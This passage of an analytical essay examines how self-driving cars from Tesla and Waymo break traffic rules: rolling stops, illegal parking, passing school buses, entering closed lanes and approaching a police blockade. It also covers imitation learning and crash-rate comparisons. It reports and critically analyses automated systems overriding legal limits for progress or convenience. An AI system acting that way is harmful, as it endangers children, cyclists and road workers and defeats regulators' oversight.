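The Tesla may have stayed behind the cyclist because its software treated the line as a hard constraint, gave crossing it a high penalty, or estimated that overtaking was too dangerous. The software may also have had no good way to plan a pass around a moving cyclist. The car's behaviour fits all four explanations. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software requires a driver to supervise it, so an impatient driver can take over and pass, as several of the Delft experts expected.

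From October 2020, a feature in test versions of the same Tesla software let cars roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign, without stopping, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The feature worked only if the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less. In early 2022, after meetings with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature. The company knew of no crashes caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue.

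This was a deliberate trade-off, because engineers had specified when saving a few seconds justified breaking the law. Many human drivers make the same trade-off, and the engineers' conditions were a reasonable attempt to limit the danger. But those conditions depended on the software detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop gives a car and its driver time to notice a pedestrian the cameras missed at first.

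Later complaints about Tesla are more ambiguous. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving in use. Some cars had run red lights, and others had entered oncoming lanes. Several of the red-light cases happened at one junction in Joppatowne, Maryland, and Tesla changed its software to deal with them. Repeated failures at a single junction suggest that the software misread the signals there. If it had put a low penalty on running red lights in general, the cases would probably have been more scattered.

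The same month, NHTSA asked Tesla about a new driving mode called "Mad Max", in which the car drives faster and changes lanes more often than under the standard settings. The driver chooses the trade-off between speed and safety, but people in other cars bear part of the risk.

### Waymo becomes more assertive

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a reputation for being timid. In late 2025 its product director Chris Ludwick told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive" and needed to do so to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. A car can be assertive without breaking any rule, for example by accepting a smaller gap at a junction or edging forward when other drivers won't let it in.

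That September, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, had stopped an empty Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They had no way to ticket a car without a driver, but California has since closed that gap, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). The U-turn may not reflect the new style of driving, because there is no public evidence of whether the software detected the sign and turned anyway or missed it.

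Waymo's cars can be too cautious in one situation and too bold in another. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of them stopping at intersections during a power cut and videos of them committing traffic violations. A single setting between cautious and assertive would therefore not describe the fleet well.

### Thousands of parking tickets

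Parking violations are the most numerous. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, according to city figures in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines came to $957,008.

| Period | Tickets | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 |
| 2026, to 17 July | 4,131 | 146 |

Growth in the fleet must explain part of the increase. Waymo now has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the latest rate is about one ticket per car every two months. Stopping in a transit zone was the most common violation, with 2,038 tickets. Other violations included obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes.

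Herger argues that "illegal parking" is a misleading name for this because the cars are mostly waiting for passengers to get in or out. He says legal spaces are so scarce that a taxi using only those would often have to stop too far away. If he is right, the tickets reflect a conflict between compliance and convenience like the one in the Ulm experiment, where most people stopped illegally to pick up a waiting man.

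The locations support that reading. One address near Fisherman's Wharf accounted for 577 tickets and another two blocks away for 369, together 11 percent of the total. Waymo receives the tickets and could tell its cars to avoid an address after the first dozen, so the company appears to have tolerated these stops, whether or not the software detected the red kerb each time. The city figures can't show whether Waymo tried to move these pick-ups and failed.

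A fine works like the weight a cost function gives to a violation. The average San Francisco ticket costs about $115. If parking officers caught one illegal stop in 100, each stop would cost an average of $1.15, which a company could easily treat as an operating cost. The fine also has little to do with the harm. A car that blocks a bike lane for a minute may force several cyclists into traffic, and they receive none of the money.

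The numbers are far smaller in Austin, Texas. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* reports $9,325 in fines since 2024, with most of the tickets issued for stopping in tow-away zones. Waymo told the *Wall Street Journal*, which obtained the records, that it did not expect different treatment over tickets. Police also had one car towed after it partly blocked an active railway crossing, which no sensible trade-off would justify.

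### Driving past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. When a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way and moved it to clear the path. The car had detected the bus, but its rule about keeping out of the bus's way wrongly overrode its rule about waiting for it.

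Here the rule conflicted with the bus's progress, not the passenger's. The engineers had chosen to help buses get through traffic and presumably never meant this to apply while children were crossing. The features had existed for some time without causing trouble, until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. A planner's priorities can therefore pass every test and still produce a new violation when engineers change a different module.

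Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The update also made staying stopped for the bus the cars' first priority.

The violations continued. The Austin school district reported 19 in a letter to Waymo that autumn, including five after the company had assured it that new software would solve the problem, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In the 24 November email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to.

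A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo with nobody inside that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on an Austin street. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

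Here the software stopped correctly, but a person gave it a wrong answer. The usual proposal for hard cases is to ask a human, but the human can be wrong too. German law requires this step before an AV breaks a rule to continue its journey. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the number of cars at 2,895 and reports six violations in Atlanta in addition to the 19 in Austin. Most of the known incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period and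 not every violation leads to a citation.

### Closed lanes and a police blockade

Waymo's official explanation for its freeway recall leaves unclear why some of its cars entered closed lanes. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed the May events, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

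That "and/or" covers both cars that didn't recognise the closure and cars that recognised the cones but drove through them to avoid something else. Only the second kind made a trade-off, though a bad one. The Phoenix cars were the first kind, since Waymo said they failed to recognise the closures. The company didn't say how many of the Bay Area cars had each problem. Its remedy addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving higher priority to staying out of them, and lowering speed when the car detects that it may be in one.

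The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. All those that could drive without a person had the new software by 29 June, and the cars returned to California's freeways about a month later. In November, three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard. Its main reason was their repeated entry into construction zones, according to a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and nothing was hit. It also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country, which affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

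An incident on 6 November also contributed to the ban. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in a traffic break while it cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a driverless Waymo that reached the stopped cars, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back into line. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, gives a bolder version, in which the car tried to speed past two patrol cars and then steer round one that blocked it.

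The software may not have recognised the patrol cars as police. Barmann wonders whether it needs flashing lights to do so. Or it may have recognised them but failed to identify the traffic break, and treated them as slow vehicles with a free lane alongside. It may also have registered an instruction to wait and given progress more weight. This last explanation seems least likely, because a company has little to gain from a car that disobeys the police, but the video can't rule it out. Waymo's summer update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detects a possible construction zone. A traffic break on an otherwise open freeway might not have triggered that response.

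Another 2026 recall more clearly separates detecting a hazard from deciding how to respond. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and then slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Stopping on a fast road risks a crash from behind, so slowing might have been a compromise between two dangers, though a poor one for a car about to enter deep water.

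### What a network copies from drivers

None of these cases proves that a car learned to break a rule by imitating people. Tesla's engineers wrote the rolling stop as a feature, and Waymo traced its first school bus problem to a conflict of priorities. Imitation is still a likely source of rule-breaking as companies rely more on learned driving.

A network trained by imitation adjusts its policy $\pi$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For recorded situations $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, it minimizes

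$$-\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

In the Michigan recordings, 88 percent of drivers who overtook a cyclist on a clear road crossed the solid line. A network trained only on these overtakings fits them best when it gives crossing a probability of 0.88. If the car then always takes the most probable action, it crosses every time, so imitating drivers can make it break the rule more often than they do.

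Deleting the illegal examples from the training data may make the network drive worse. Only the 12 percent of overtakings that stayed in the lane would remain, and most of those resemble CLOSE PASS. Unless the data also included many drivers who waited, the network would learn to pass cyclists legally but too closely. Engineers can add recordings of patient drivers, reward the network for waiting, or check its plans against explicit rules. For each option, they must decide which human violations to keep.

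The same applies to school buses. If a network had been trained on data from the Austin street in January, that data would have included five human drivers passing the bus. The Waymo stopped at first, which suggests that its software did more than copy the traffic around it.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it also said that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That is about 92 percent fewer.

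Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had published a comparison of this kind earlier in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They calculated Waymo's crash rate per mile from the crashes it must report to the government. For the human rate, they used police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives most and for injuries not reported to police. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with pedestrians was 92 percent lower than the human rate, and its rate with cyclists was 82 percent lower.

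These are large differences, and the method is much fairer than a comparison with national averages. Its weak points are that the adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate and that the company's own staff did the work. The human rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo can beat it by a wide margin without matching the careful and competent driver that British law uses as its standard.

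Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show much about how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo passed 100 million miles only in July 2025. Tesla also publishes favourable figures for Full Self-Driving, but a person supervises most of those miles, so the figures measure the driver and the software together.

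A fleet can have a low crash rate and still break traffic rules often, because most violations happen when nobody is in the way. Illegally passing a school bus injures a child only if one is in the car's path and the car fails to brake. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, when NHTSA estimates its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A dozen events can hardly affect a crash rate measured over tens of millions of miles.

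For the same reason, the absence of collisions is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the cars had a 20 percent chance of hitting someone on each pass, there would be about a 7 percent chance of completing all 12 without a collision. The actual risk was presumably lower than that, and Waymo notes that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout.

Crashes can also happen without a clear violation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. At 17 miles per hour, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs about 8 metres to stop. Driving more slowly past the school would have delayed the car by a few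 seconds, but parking tickets and traffic citations would not record that choice.

Violations also tend to come in clusters, because every car runs the same software. Five Waymos entered closed construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. The comparison by Kusano and colleagues excludes freeways, so it can't be used to answer California's question about whether the cars are safe around freeway construction crews.
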